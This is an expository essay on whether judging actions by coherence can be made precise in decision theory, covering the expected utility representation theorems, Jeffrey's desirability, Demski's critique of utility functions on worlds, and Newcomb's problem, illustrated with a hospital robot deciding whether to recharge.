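# Can judging actions by their coherence be given a precise form in decision theory?

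## What does it mean to judge an action by its coherence?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its possible actions, given its beliefs and desires. An agent, in the broad sense found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, is any being that can act. The usual example is a person, but a robot can also be an agent. Standard decision theory takes no position on which goals are worth having. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the theory concerns the conditions that an agent's beliefs, desires and preferences should satisfy in any situation, and what matters is how these attitudes cohere.

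Coherence in this sense is an internal standard, so an agent with horrible or silly aims can meet it by pursuing them sensibly. A commenter on the forum post *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory* recalls an early attempt to compute an optimal diet, which came out at 500 gallons of vinegar a day. The arithmetic was correct, but the calculation didn't include a check on whether the goal was sensible.

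People seem to judge actions by their coherence all the time when they deliberate. They drop an idea because it does not fit with their other desires, beliefs or plans. It is much less clear whether anyone can turn that capacity into an exact rule, such as calculating a particular number for every option and choosing the option with the highest.

### A robot with a low battery

Suppose a hospital robot with a low battery is carrying medicine to a ward. Its options, the actions it can choose between, are to deliver now or recharge first. Whether the charge would last the trip is outside its control, and decision theorists call such a fact a state of the world. An outcome is what results from an option, described in as much detail as the agent cares about. There are three outcomes here: the medicine arrives on time, it arrives late, or the robot stops in a corridor and someone has to find it.

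| | Charge would last (probability 0.7) | Charge would run out (probability 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver now | medicine on time | robot stranded |
| Recharge first | medicine late | medicine late |

The robot prefers arriving on time to arriving late, and arriving late to being stranded. "Prefers" here means only that the robot ranks one outcome above another, whether or not it has feelings.

This ranking does not settle the choice. Delivering now is a lottery, an option whose possible outcomes have stated probabilities. It has a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, while recharging gives the middle outcome for certain. To compare them, the robot needs to know how far the middle outcome lies from the other two. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed a way to measure this. Suppose "on time" is set at 10 and "stranded" at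 0. The value of "late" then depends on which gamble between those two outcomes is exactly as good to the robot as "late" for certain. If that gamble has an 80% chance of "on time", then "late" gets 8. This assignment of numbers to outcomes is a utility function, u.

The expected utility of an option a is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by probability:

EU(a) = sum over outcomes o of P(o given a) × u(o)

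Delivering now has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and recharging first has an expected utility of 1 × 8 = 8. The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, so the robot should recharge.

The scale and zero point of the utilities are arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by five and add 20, the outcomes become worth 70, 60 and 20, delivering scores 55, recharging scores 60, and recharging is still the better choice. But the relative spacing between outcomes can change which choice is better. If "late" is worth 6 instead of 8, the robot still ranks the three outcomes in the same order, yet delivering now wins by 7 to 6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* makes the same point with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella, where the better choice differs between two utility functions that rank the outcomes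 identically.

In the lecture notes *Utility*, Schwarz uses "utility" for everything that motivates an agent, including bodily cravings, moral commitments and the agent's idea of what kind of person to be. Utility in this framework likewise need not be money or pleasure, and the robot's utilities could reflect a promise to a nurse.

### Three things called coherence

In *Coherence*, Worsnip complains that philosophers use the term in a "bewildering variety of ways". Worsnip's loose starting point is that a set of mental states is coherent when its members fit together and incoherent when they clash. People use "coherent action" in three more definite senses, and an action can be coherent in one sense but not in another.

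A set of preferences has preference coherence if it obeys certain constraints. The best known is transitivity, which requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C as well. Suppose the robot has a third option, handing the medicine to a porter, and prefers delivering to recharging, recharging to the porter, and the porter to delivering. These preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity. Worsnip would call this a formal clash, because anyone can spot it without knowing what the options are.

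Coherence as fit is how well an action agrees with the agent's beliefs, goals, plans and commitments taken together. Thagard and Millgram describe decision making this way in *Inference to the Best Plan*. On their account, people adopt whole plans rather than choosing actions in isolation, and they may give a goal lower priority if it fits badly with the rest. Fit usually depends on content. In Worsnip's example, the belief that the cat has muddy paws fits with the belief that it has been outside, unless there is a tub of mud indoors. Similarly, whether recharging fits with the robot's other attitudes depends on what it believes about the charging dock and how urgently it thinks the ward needs the medicine.

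Run-to-run consistency is how far an agent does the same thing when the same situation is repeated. It comes up mostly in research on AI systems. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides it into whether repeated attempts succeed or fail alike, whether the agent takes similar steps each time, and whether the cost stays steady. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) define a related quantity, "error-incoherence", as the share of a system's error that comes from variance (scatter around its average behaviour) rather than bias (the squared distance of that average from the target).

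The robot example shows how this measure differs from the other two ideas. Suppose recharging is the correct answer, scored 1, and delivering is scored 0. A robot that always delivers has an error made up entirely of bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A robot that recharges nine times in ten has an expected squared error of 0.1, of which 0.01 is bias and 0.09 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.9, which is worse even though this robot is nearly always right. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this. They designed the measure to describe what kind of errors a system makes, regardless of how many it makes.

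An agent can also be perfectly repeatable and have incoherent preferences. For example, the robot with circular preferences might make the same choice every time it faces a given pair of options. Conversely, an agent with coherent preferences can vary its choices. If the utility of "late" is 7, both of the original options have an expected utility of 7, so a robot with coherent preferences could toss a coin between them and choose differently from one run to the next. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to much of the work on AI systems, because a perfectly coherent agent can give conflicting answers when it is indifferent or when the question has several reasonable readings. The paper counts two answers as incompatible only if no single agent could sincerely stand behind both.

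Fit and preference coherence are harder to distinguish, but either can fail without the other. Suppose the robot intends to deliver by noon, believes that it must leave now to do so, and intends to recharge instead. Its preferences among the three options may be coherent, but its intentions and beliefs conflict. A defender of expected utility will probably reply that the commitment to noon belongs in the description of the outcomes, so that "late, with a commitment broken" should score less than 8. This may well be right, but somebody then has to decide how much less, and a judgement of fit was meant to help with that. Conversely, recharging might fit everything the robot has planned for the morning even though its preferences about which floor to clean first are cyclic.

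### From a constraint to a score

Transitivity constrains sets of preferences, but the rule we want has to compare single actions. It is not obvious how to get such a rule from a constraint like transitivity.

A robot can obey transitivity and rank any option first. Three options give three pairs to compare, so without ties there are eight possible patterns of preference. Transitivity excludes only the two circular ones, and each option comes top in two of the remaining six. Transitivity also doesn't determine how a robot with circular preferences should fix them. Reversing any one of the three preferences breaks the circle, and each reversal puts a different option on top.

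Philosophers call requirements of this type "wide-scope". As Worsnip explains, an agent can comply by revising any one of the attitudes that jointly clash, and the requirement doesn't determine which one.

The decision theorist Martin Peterson, quoted in *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory*, complains that orthodox theory has the same defect. He imagines a forty-year-old woman who wants advice on whether to divorce her husband. Under the orthodox approach, she must work out her preferences over a very large set of risky acts, including the divorce, and check that they meet the structural requirements. If they do, she may do whatever she likes. Peterson would instead have her assign utilities and probabilities to the outcomes and then compute which act is best. This does produce advice, but it assumes that she can supply the numbers.

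The complaint is fair up to a point, but a constraint can guide a choice once some preferences are in place. The robot began by judging "late" for certain to be as good as an 80% chance of "on time" with "stranded" as the alternative. It had no opinion yet about setting off with a 70% chance that the charge would last. If it also prefers a higher chance of the better outcome to a lower one, it must rank the 80% gamble above the 70% gamble, and coherence then requires it to rank recharging above delivering. The robot can therefore use its judgement about an easy case to settle a hard one. A representation theorem, which is a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising some score, does this for a whole set of preferences at once, though it still needs preferences to start from.

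The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory raises a further worry. Expected utility theory seems to require an agent both to have consistent attitudes and to prefer the means that serve its ends. The representation theorems appear to show that these two requirements are the same. But an agent can be consistent in many ways, and perhaps not all of them amount to preferring the means that serve its ends.

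Coherence as fit has its own version of the difficulty. In *Coherence and Incoherence*, Fogal and Risberg point out that attitudes can fit, clash or do neither. For example, someone might intend to go for a run, believe that dinner requires buying pasta and intend to call their mother, all of which are unrelated. Fogal and Risberg argue that most recent theories of coherence only prohibit clashes, so these theories cannot distinguish this person from one whose attitudes support each other. Similarly, if the robot only screened for clashes, it might approve both a recharge that serves its plan and a pointless lap of the lobby that conflicts with nothing. To choose between them, it needs degrees of support, which Thagard and Millgram represent with weighted links between actions and goals. Where the weights come from is a separate question.

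### Four tests for a precise form

A proposal for judging actions by coherence could be precise in one respect and very vague in another, so it helps to check it against four requirements separately.

1. The object test: is it clear what receives the score, and what the agent is comparing it with?
2. The verdict test: does applying the proposal to a decision pick out at least one option and, ties aside, exclude the others?
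3. The computation test: could the agent work out the score with the information, time and computing power it has?
4. The violation test: is there some possible behaviour that would break the rule?

The object test is not trivial, because a theory can be mathematically exact and still attach many of its numbers to things that are not options. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the agent ranks every possible assignment of outcomes to states. For the robot, this includes an "act" that no robot could choose, which leaves it stranded with a flat battery even in the state where the charge would last. A theory must also settle how finely to divide up outcomes. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review of a book by José Luis Bermúdez, lists this among the questions that decision theory must answer. For example, the answer determines whether "late" and "late, with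 a commitment broken" are one outcome or two.

Transitivity alone fails the verdict test, as the count of patterns showed. Expected utility passes it once the probabilities and utilities are in place.

The computation test requires more than many decision theorists claim to provide. Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* presents expected utility as a way to assess the results of a decision procedure, not as a procedure itself, so the robot could follow a crude rule such as "recharge below 20%" and count as rational if its choices come out right. Some philosophers would go further and keep coherence out of deliberation altogether. According to *Coherence, First-Personal Deliberation, and Crossword Puzzles* (Daoust 2023), Niko Kolodny holds that a deliberating agent should attend only to its reasons and evidence, while Worsnip argues that coherence has a place in deliberation. If Kolodny is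 right, an agent has no need to compute its own coherence. This report still keeps the test, because a rule meant to capture what an agent does when it compares its options has to be one the agent could follow.

The violation test needs some independent way to fix the agent's beliefs and desires. Schwarz observes that no pattern of behaviour can by itself violate expected utility maximisation, because we can always imagine that the agent has a basic desire to behave in just that way. A robot that circles the car park until its battery dies maximises expected utility if that is what it wants to do. In Schwarz's example, we can safely assume that players in a world chess tournament want to win and know where the pieces are, and then we can easily find choices that fail the standard. Likewise, setting off for the ward breaks the rule if we have independent grounds for setting the robot's utilities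 at 10, 8 and 0 and its probability that the charge will last at 0.7.

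## When do coherent preferences yield a numerical score?

The robot's score of 8 for "late" came from a single judgement, that "late" for certain is as good as an 80% chance of "on time". Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that this way of getting numbers works for any agent whose preferences over lotteries obey four axioms. Their theorem assumes that every outcome counts as a lottery that yields it for certain, and that a mixture of any two lotteries is also a lottery. The agent must also treat a lottery whose prizes are lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same overall chances.

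Below, A ≽ B means the agent finds A at least as good as B, A ≻ B means it finds A strictly better, and A ~ B means it finds them equally good. The lottery pA + (1 − p)B gives A with probability p and B otherwise.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries. | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
| Transitivity | The comparisons never run in a circle. | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
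| Continuity | Some gamble between a better and a worse lottery is exactly as good as one in the middle. | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then B ~ pA + (1 − p)C for some p from 0 to 1 |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. | A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p above 0 |

If preferences are complete and transitive, we can rank a finite set of options and assign numbers that match the ranking. But we can't safely compare gambles by averaging these numbers, because the ranking doesn't fix the distances between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two pairs of options, one numbered 2 and 4 and the other 0 and 5. A fifty-fifty gamble over the first pair averages 3, and one over the second averages 2.5. If we raise the 5 to 10, the four options keep the same order,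 but the second gamble now averages 5 and ranks above the first. Fixing the distances requires two further conditions, continuity and independence.

Continuity excludes outcomes that are infinitely worse than others. Suppose the robot would not accept even a tiny chance of being stranded to arrive on time rather than late. Then no value of p makes the gamble exactly as good as "late", so "late" has no number. Many people say they feel this way about risking their lives for $10. But the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a very small chance of being killed by a car (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

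Independence has to hold in both directions, although the encyclopedia states only the forward half. Suppose a robot ranks being on time for certain above everything else, but treats a 99% chance of it as no better than being stranded. This robot satisfies the first three axioms and the forward half of independence, but violates the backward half. No expected utility could describe its preferences, because a 99% chance of being on time would have a higher expected utility than being stranded.

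Real people violate independence too. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices, which the encyclopedia presents as draws from 100 numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whichever ticket comes up, and the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. In the second choice, one option pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and the other pays $2,500 on 33, and both pay nothing on the remaining tickets. Many people take the sure $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. If we set the utility of $0 at 0, the first preference requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utility function fits both. It is disputed whether these people are making a mistake, and the answer depends on why anyone should obey the axioms.

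### Building the score

The proof of the theorem is a procedure for constructing the utility function, and we can follow it with the robot's three outcomes.

1. Find the best outcome and the worst, and give them 1 and 0. Completeness and transitivity guarantee that a finite list has a best and a worst. For the robot, u(on time) = 1 and u(stranded) = 0. (If every outcome is equally good, they all get the same number and the work is done.)
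2. For every other outcome, find the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with chance p of the best and 1 − p of the worst. That p is the outcome's utility. Continuity guarantees that there is such a p, so u(late) = 0.8.
3. Take any lottery and replace each outcome in it with the gamble that matched it in step 2. Independence guarantees that the new lottery is exactly as good as the old one.
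4. Multiply out the chances. Every lottery has now become a gamble between the best outcome and the worst, and the agent prefers whichever lottery gives the higher chance of the best.

Steps 2 and 4 also rely, less obviously, on independence, because it makes a higher chance of the best outcome better. Compare an 80% chance of "on time" with a 70% chance, where "stranded" is the alternative in both. Both gambles include a 70% chance of "on time" and a 20% chance of "stranded". They differ only in the remaining 10%, where one gives "on time" and the other "stranded". Under independence, the common part doesn't affect the robot's preference, so the 80% gamble is better. Two different values of p therefore can't both match "late".

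To illustrate steps 3 and 4, suppose the robot can also top up its battery for five minutes. This gives it a 30% chance of arriving on time, a 60% chance of arriving late and a 10% chance of being stranded. The robot replaces "late" with its matching gamble, which makes the chance of "on time" 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.78 and the chance of "stranded" 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.22. Topping up is therefore worth 0.78, which ranks it below recharging fully (0.8) and above delivering now (0.7).

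The 0.78 is also the expected utility of topping up, 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0. Each utility is already a probability of getting the best outcome, and combining these probabilities gives their weighted average, so the theorem doesn't simply assume that agents ought to average utilities. Because the robot's preferences are transitive, its ranking of the replacement gambles also applies to the original options.

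Conversely, any agent that ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function on outcomes obeys all four axioms. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) formalises the theorem in the proof-checking program Lean 4, covering both the existence and the uniqueness of the utility function.

"Uniqueness" here means that the function is fixed except for its scale and zero point. Suppose someone describes the same robot with another function, v, and v also ranks every lottery by its expected value. The robot is indifferent between "late" and the 80% gamble, so v(late) has to equal 0.8 × v(on time) + 0.2 × v(stranded). The same reasoning applies to every outcome, which gives

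v(o) = a × u(o) + b, where b = v(stranded) and a = v(on time) − v(stranded).

We can choose any b and any positive a, and these choices fix every value of v, as with a temperature scale. The gap between "late" and "stranded" is four times the gap between "on time" and "late" on every permitted scale, so that comparison is meaningful. We can't meaningfully say that "on time" is 25% better than "late", or that one robot has a stronger preference for delivering than another, since each robot's scale is set separately.

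### Where the probabilities come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have given probabilities, but in most decisions someone has to estimate them, as someone must have done for the robot's 0.7. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mountaineer who has good weather statistics but still has to judge whether they apply to a particular summit on a particular day.

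Savage's 1954 theorem derives the probabilities and utilities together from preferences. Its options are acts, which assign an outcome to every state of the world. The central idea is that we can learn what an agent believes from the bets it prefers. If the robot would rather bet on the charge lasting than on a coin landing heads, for the same prize, it considers the charge lasting more likely than heads.

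We can measure the robot's probability as exactly as we like. Suppose it tosses a coin ten times, which can produce 1,024 sequences, and has no preference between bets on any two of them. It prefers a bet that the charge would last to a bet on 716 of the sequences, but it prefers a bet on 717 of them to the bet on the charge. Its probability that the charge would last is then between 716/1,024 and 717/1,024, or about 0.7. More tosses would narrow the range further.

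Savage needs six axioms for this when the number of outcomes is finite:

- The agent's preferences over acts are complete and transitive.
- If two acts give the same outcome in some states, what that shared outcome is makes no difference to which act is better. This is the sure-thing principle, and it takes the place of independence.
- The ranking of outcomes is the same whichever state they occur in.
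- The size of the prize does not affect which event the agent would rather bet on.
- The agent is not indifferent between all acts.
- The states divide finely enough that changing an act's outcome in a small enough part of them never overturns a strict preference. The coin tosses illustrate this.

An agent that satisfies them has exactly one probability function P, and a utility function u that is fixed up to scale and zero point. It ranks every act f by

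U(f) = sum over states s of P(s) × u(f(s)).

Savage's theorem gets a remarkable amount out of preferences alone, but it requires the agent to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, even the ones that no agent could choose. The encyclopedia argues that the axioms make this problem worse. They require the ranking of outcomes to be the same in every state, so if someone likes lemonade better on hot days than on cold ones, we have to split "drink lemonade" into "drink lemonade in hot weather" and "drink lemonade in cold weather". The agent must then rank acts that yield "drink lemonade in hot weather" on a cold day, and describing outcomes more carefully adds more of these nonsensical acts.

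The encyclopedia's other objection is that the sure-thing principle is plausible only if the agent's acts don't affect how likely the states are. A smoker deciding whether to quit can't treat "I live to eighty" as a state, because quitting changes its probability. Whoever applies the theorem must choose states that are independent of the acts, which requires already knowing some of the beliefs that the theorem was supposed to derive from the agent's preferences.

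### Acts, states and outcomes as propositions

In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory that avoids both problems, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved its representation theorem. The theory treats acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, such as "I deliver now", "the charge would last" and "the medicine arrives late", and the agent has beliefs and preferences about all of them. An option is a proposition that the agent can make true.

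The score of a proposition is its desirability. To calculate it, we divide the proposition into mutually exclusive ways in which it could be true and take the average of their desirabilities, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true:

Des(A) = sum over i of P(Aᵢ given A) × Des(Aᵢ)

For "I deliver now" this gives 7, as before, but the parts don't have to be final outcomes. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains this with one of Savage's examples of an outcome, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp, and a swimmer with cramp might drown, so how good the swim is depends on how likely cramp and drowning are. Bolker's theorem assumes that every proposition divides further in this way, so values at every level of description depend on beliefs about what might happen next.

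The main condition on preferences is called averaging. For any two propositions A and B that can't both be true:

- if A ≻ B, then A ≻ (A or B) ≻ B;
- if A ~ B, then A ~ (A or B) ~ B.

If the robot would rather learn that the medicine arrived on time than that it arrived late, it should rank learning only that the medicine arrived between the two. Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, describes the mathematical problem as finding every ranking with this averaging property, with expected value as the standard example.

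Averaging is a much weaker requirement than independence. Independence applies to mixtures in any proportion, whereas a proposition in Jeffrey's theory keeps the probability the agent actually gives it. As Broome says, the other theories sometimes require gambles that could not exist, such as one that yields fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* counts this as a strong reason to prefer the Bolker–Jeffrey framework to Savage's. In the Bolker–Jeffrey framework, an agent never has to rank things it considers impossible, and it can have beliefs about its own actions. Averaging is also compatible with the preferences that Allais described.

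Bolker's theorem needs a further condition, impartiality, which is harder to motivate. Suppose A and B are equally good and C is better than both, and no two of them can be true together. If "A or C" is as good as "B or C", then A and B must be equally probable, because the less probable one would dilute C less. Impartiality requires this test of equal probability to give the same answer whichever C we use, provided C is not as good as A and B. Jeffrey admitted, "The axiom is there because we need it". Broome points out that we can explain the test only by assuming that desirabilities are weighted averages, which is what the theorem is meant to prove. But he finds the same flaw in Savage's axiom about the size of the prize, so this isn't a reason to prefer Savage.

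If an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfy averaging and impartiality, the agent can be described as maximising desirability, but this description is unique only in a much weaker sense. The table describes the same robot in two ways, and in both, a proposition that is certain to be true has a desirability of 0.

| | Probability, first description | Desirability, first description | Probability, second description | Desirability, second description |
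|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0.60 | 2 | 0.45 | 8 |
| Late | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Stranded | 0.15 | −8 | 0.30 | −12 |

The first description keeps the spacing of the robot's original 10, 8 and 0. The second seems to describe a different robot, one that thinks stranding is twice as likely. Yet both descriptions rank everything we can build from the three propositions in the same order. "On time or late" has a desirability of about 1.4 in the first description and 5.1 in the second, which is between "on time" and "late" in both. "Late or stranded" gets −3 and about −6.5, and "on time or stranded" gets 0 in both. We therefore can't tell from the robot's preferences which description is right.

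They don't even settle whether the robot considers "stranded" less likely than "late". Steele and Stefánsson (2020) explain in *Notes to Decision Theory* that this is unavoidable. If two probability functions on a set of propositions like Bolker's agree about which of any two propositions is more probable, they must be the same function.

The relative spacing of the outcomes is not fixed either. "Late" is 80% of the way from "stranded" to "on time" in the first description and 60% in the second. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's procedure would have settled the spacing from the robot's preferences between gambles with stated probabilities, but Jeffrey's theory does not use such gambles.

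In general, the permitted changes are

Des′ = (a × Des + b) / (c × Des + d) and P′ = P × (c × Des + d),

where ad − bc is positive, the new probabilities add up to 1, and c × Des + d is positive for every proposition. The table uses a = 3, b = 0, c = −1/8 and d = 1. This works only if nothing the robot considers possible has a desirability of 8 or more in the first description, since its new probability would then be zero or negative. If desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, every value of c other than 0 fails in this way for some proposition, and we are back to choosing a scale and a zero point.

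According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Joyce and Richard Bradley also restore uniqueness. Joyce adds conditions on which propositions the agent considers more probable, and Bradley adds "if … then" propositions to the set that the agent ranks. Joyce does not think the original result is a defect, though, because he thinks we shouldn't expect reasonable conditions on someone's preferences to reveal exactly what the person believes.

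### Does utility need complete worlds?

In Jeffrey's theory, an agent can evaluate "I deliver now" without first evaluating every complete way the world could be. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski (2020) uses this point to argue against a view he calls "reductive utility". This view holds that each possible world is, more or less, a complete physical configuration of the universe, that a rational agent's preferences are a function from these worlds to numbers, and that a computer could calculate that function to any desired accuracy.

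Demski's counterexample is an agent whose preference is easy to state but whose utility function on worlds is not computable. The agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does, and on any given day it is happy to wait until tomorrow. We can write each world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the press and 0 everywhere else. A program that calculates the utility of a world would have to check the digits one by one for a 1. If the string contains only zeros, the program never finishes, because after any finite number of zeros the next digit might still be a 1.

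Demski's alternative is to drop the function on worlds and keep only expectations about events, as in Jeffrey's theory. The agent needs a probability that it will ever press the button, and it needs to update that probability as the days pass. Suppose it starts with a 10% chance of never pressing, a 45% chance of pressing on day one, 22.5% on day two, and so on, halving each day. Its expected utility starts at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. After four days without a press, the chance that it will ever press has fallen to 36%, and its expected utility is −2.8. Every step is simple arithmetic, and the agent never has to evaluate an endless string. (As Demski says, this agent would press the button at once, since pressing guarantees 10.)

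The expectations do have to cohere with one another. For any events E and A, the value of E must be the average of the values of "E and A" and "E and not A", weighted by their probabilities given E. But neither side of the equation has to be calculated from the other, and no bottom level of complete worlds is needed. Demski would eventually replace even Jeffrey's axioms with a looser standard from logical induction, a theory of how to hold beliefs about mathematical claims that one has not yet proved or refuted. Under that standard, the agent may update its expectations in any way, as long as nobody can too easily exploit them with a series of bets.

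Vanessa Kosoy objected in the comments that expectations can be uncomputable too. Suppose a series of coin flips picks a computer program at random, and the button goes down on day n if the program halts after n steps. We can easily simulate this day by day. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no computer can calculate. So switching from worlds to events helps with Demski's example but not with this similar one. Kosoy also doubts that we need preferences like these, since they can leave an agent with no best plan. If pressing later is always slightly better but never pressing is terrible, then every plan to press is worse than the plan to press one day later. Demski replies that such an agent should aim to limit its losses rather than look for the best plan.

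A commenter called zulupineapple made the simpler objection that we don't have to describe worlds as endless strings. If the agent cares only about whether the button is ever pressed, two worlds are enough, and the utility function is a table with two rows. Demski answered that the agent can observe only whether the button has been pressed so far, so its picture of the world ought to be built from such observations. I think this only partly defends the original argument, because an agent's utility function could be coarser than its beliefs.

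Schwarz describes a middle position that the argument does not affect. David Lewis identified outcomes with "value-level propositions", which on the usual understanding settle everything the agent cares about and may leave the rest open. A utility function over these propositions need not involve particles. Kosoy's own proposal similarly defines utility over people, buildings or whatever else the agent values, and lets the agent learn the underlying physics later.

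Another commenter, johnswentworth, disputed the assumption that an agent must be able to calculate its utility function. A general can judge that one move makes victory more likely than another without being able to calculate the probability of victory. If that is right, the button agent might have a utility function on worlds without ever computing it, and the counterexample refutes only the third claim of reductive utility. Demski later conceded much of this. He wrote that he had bundled separate points into a false dichotomy, and that the post shows a plausibly more useful alternative to one particular view that includes utility functions. That more modest conclusion seems right. Coherent expectations over events are enough for a score, and a function on complete worlds is one way to get them.

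### What the theorems take as given

These theorems prove that if an agent's preferences already have the right structure, the agent can be described as maximising some score. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* says that the structure has to be "sufficiently rich and coherent", and richness is itself a demanding requirement. The robot has three options this morning, but the theorems require it to rank infinitely many lotteries, acts or propositions. Jeffrey suggested a weaker standard, which allows an agent to have gaps in its preferences if it could fill them without breaking the other axioms.

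The theorems also don't determine which coherent preferences an agent should have. A robot that scores "late" at 6 instead of 8 should deliver rather than recharge, and it satisfies every axiom too.

The theorems let us derive utilities from preferences, but they don't show that preferences explain utilities. As a commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* points out, we could just as well start with probabilities and desirabilities, adopt Jeffrey's averaging formula as an axiom, and derive the preferences.

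Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, doubts that people have these preferences before they analyse a decision. He thinks they construct their probabilities and preferences during the analysis. He treats an expected utility calculation as an argument by analogy, which compares the decision to that of a gambler in a game of pure chance, and he thinks a different argument is sometimes more convincing. If Shafer is right, then when the robot's designers ask what chance of "on time" would be as good as "late", they may be creating the answer rather than finding it. The theorem can turn that answer into a score, but it doesn't supply the judgement behind the answer.

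## Which formula scores an action when choosing it is itself evidence?

The expected utility formula weights each outcome by "P(o given a)", its probability given the option. "Given" can refer to what the robot's choice is a sign of or to what the choice would cause. These usually match, but sometimes an option is a sign of something it does not cause.

Suppose a worn battery cell makes the charge more likely to run out and also causes a slight voltage drop that inclines the robot to recharge. Before deciding, the robot thinks it is equally likely to deliver or recharge. It would put the chance that the charge will last at 0.9 if it learned that it had chosen to deliver, and at 0.5 if it learned that it had chosen to recharge. Overall, the chance is still 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

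If we use the probabilities given the choice, delivering now scores 0.9 × 10 = 9, more than the 8 for recharging. If we consider only what delivering would cause, the chance stays at 0.7, because setting off does not repair the cell. Delivering then scores 0.7 × 10 = 7, less than recharging.

The evidential formula uses the probability of each state once we suppose that the agent has chosen the option:

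V(a) = sum over states s of P(s given a) × u(a and s)

This is Jeffrey's desirability formula applied to options. The causal formula uses the probability that the state would hold if the agent took the option:

U(a) = sum over states s of P(if the agent did a, s would hold) × u(a and s)

In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1981) built the causal formula from propositions of the form "If I were to do a, then c would happen". They took V to measure how welcome the news of an act would be, and U to measure how well the act would achieve the agent's goals.

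Such propositions can be awkward. If the robot has not tossed a coin, perhaps it is neither true that the coin would have landed heads nor true that it would have landed tails, and then the probabilities do not add up to 1. In *Causal decision theory* (1981), David Lewis avoids this by building the causal facts into the states. Each of Lewis's states, K, is a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does now, and the score is

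U(a) = sum over K of P(K) × u(a and K).

Lewis's formula works only with the right states. Arntzenius (2007) illustrates this in *No Regrets* with two bets on a baseball game. The Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. If the states are the two possible results of the game, the Yankees bet is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70 and the Red Sox bet is worth −$0.70. But if the states are "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", the Red Sox bet is $1 better in both. The second comparison goes wrong because the choice of bet affects which state holds. The evidential formula gives the same score however we divide up the states, so we can use it without judging which states the action affects.

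Coherent preferences do not settle which formula is right. Bolker's theorem supports the evidential formula, and Brad Armendt proved a representation theorem for the causal one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, James Joyce proved a general theorem in 1999 that yields either formula, depending on how we interpret its probabilities.

### Newcomb's problem

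The best-known case in which the formulas disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box. It can take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already guessed what the agent will do, and has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it guessed that the agent would take that box alone. Whichever option an agent chooses, the predictor is right 99 times in 100, and the agent knows all this.

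| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If each dollar is worth one unit of utility, the evidential scores are

V(closed box only) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

Taking one box still has the higher evidential score with a much less accurate predictor, as long as it is right more than 50.05% of the time.

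The causal score uses the agent's probability q that the million is already in the box. The agent's choice can't change what is there, so q is the same for both options. Taking one box scores 1,000,000q and taking both scores 1,000,000q + 1,000, so taking both scores 1,000 more whatever q is.

The main argument for taking one box is that, on average, people who do so leave with $990,000 and people who take both leave with $11,000. Everyone can foresee this, and money is all that anyone wants here, so it seems strange to call the poorer group the rational one.

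The best argument for taking both boxes is probably one adapted from Arntzenius. Suppose a friend who shares your beliefs and goals has looked inside the closed box, but may only advise you what to do. The friend will advise you to take both boxes whether the closed one is full or empty. You already know what a better-informed friend would recommend, so it is hard to see why you should do anything else.

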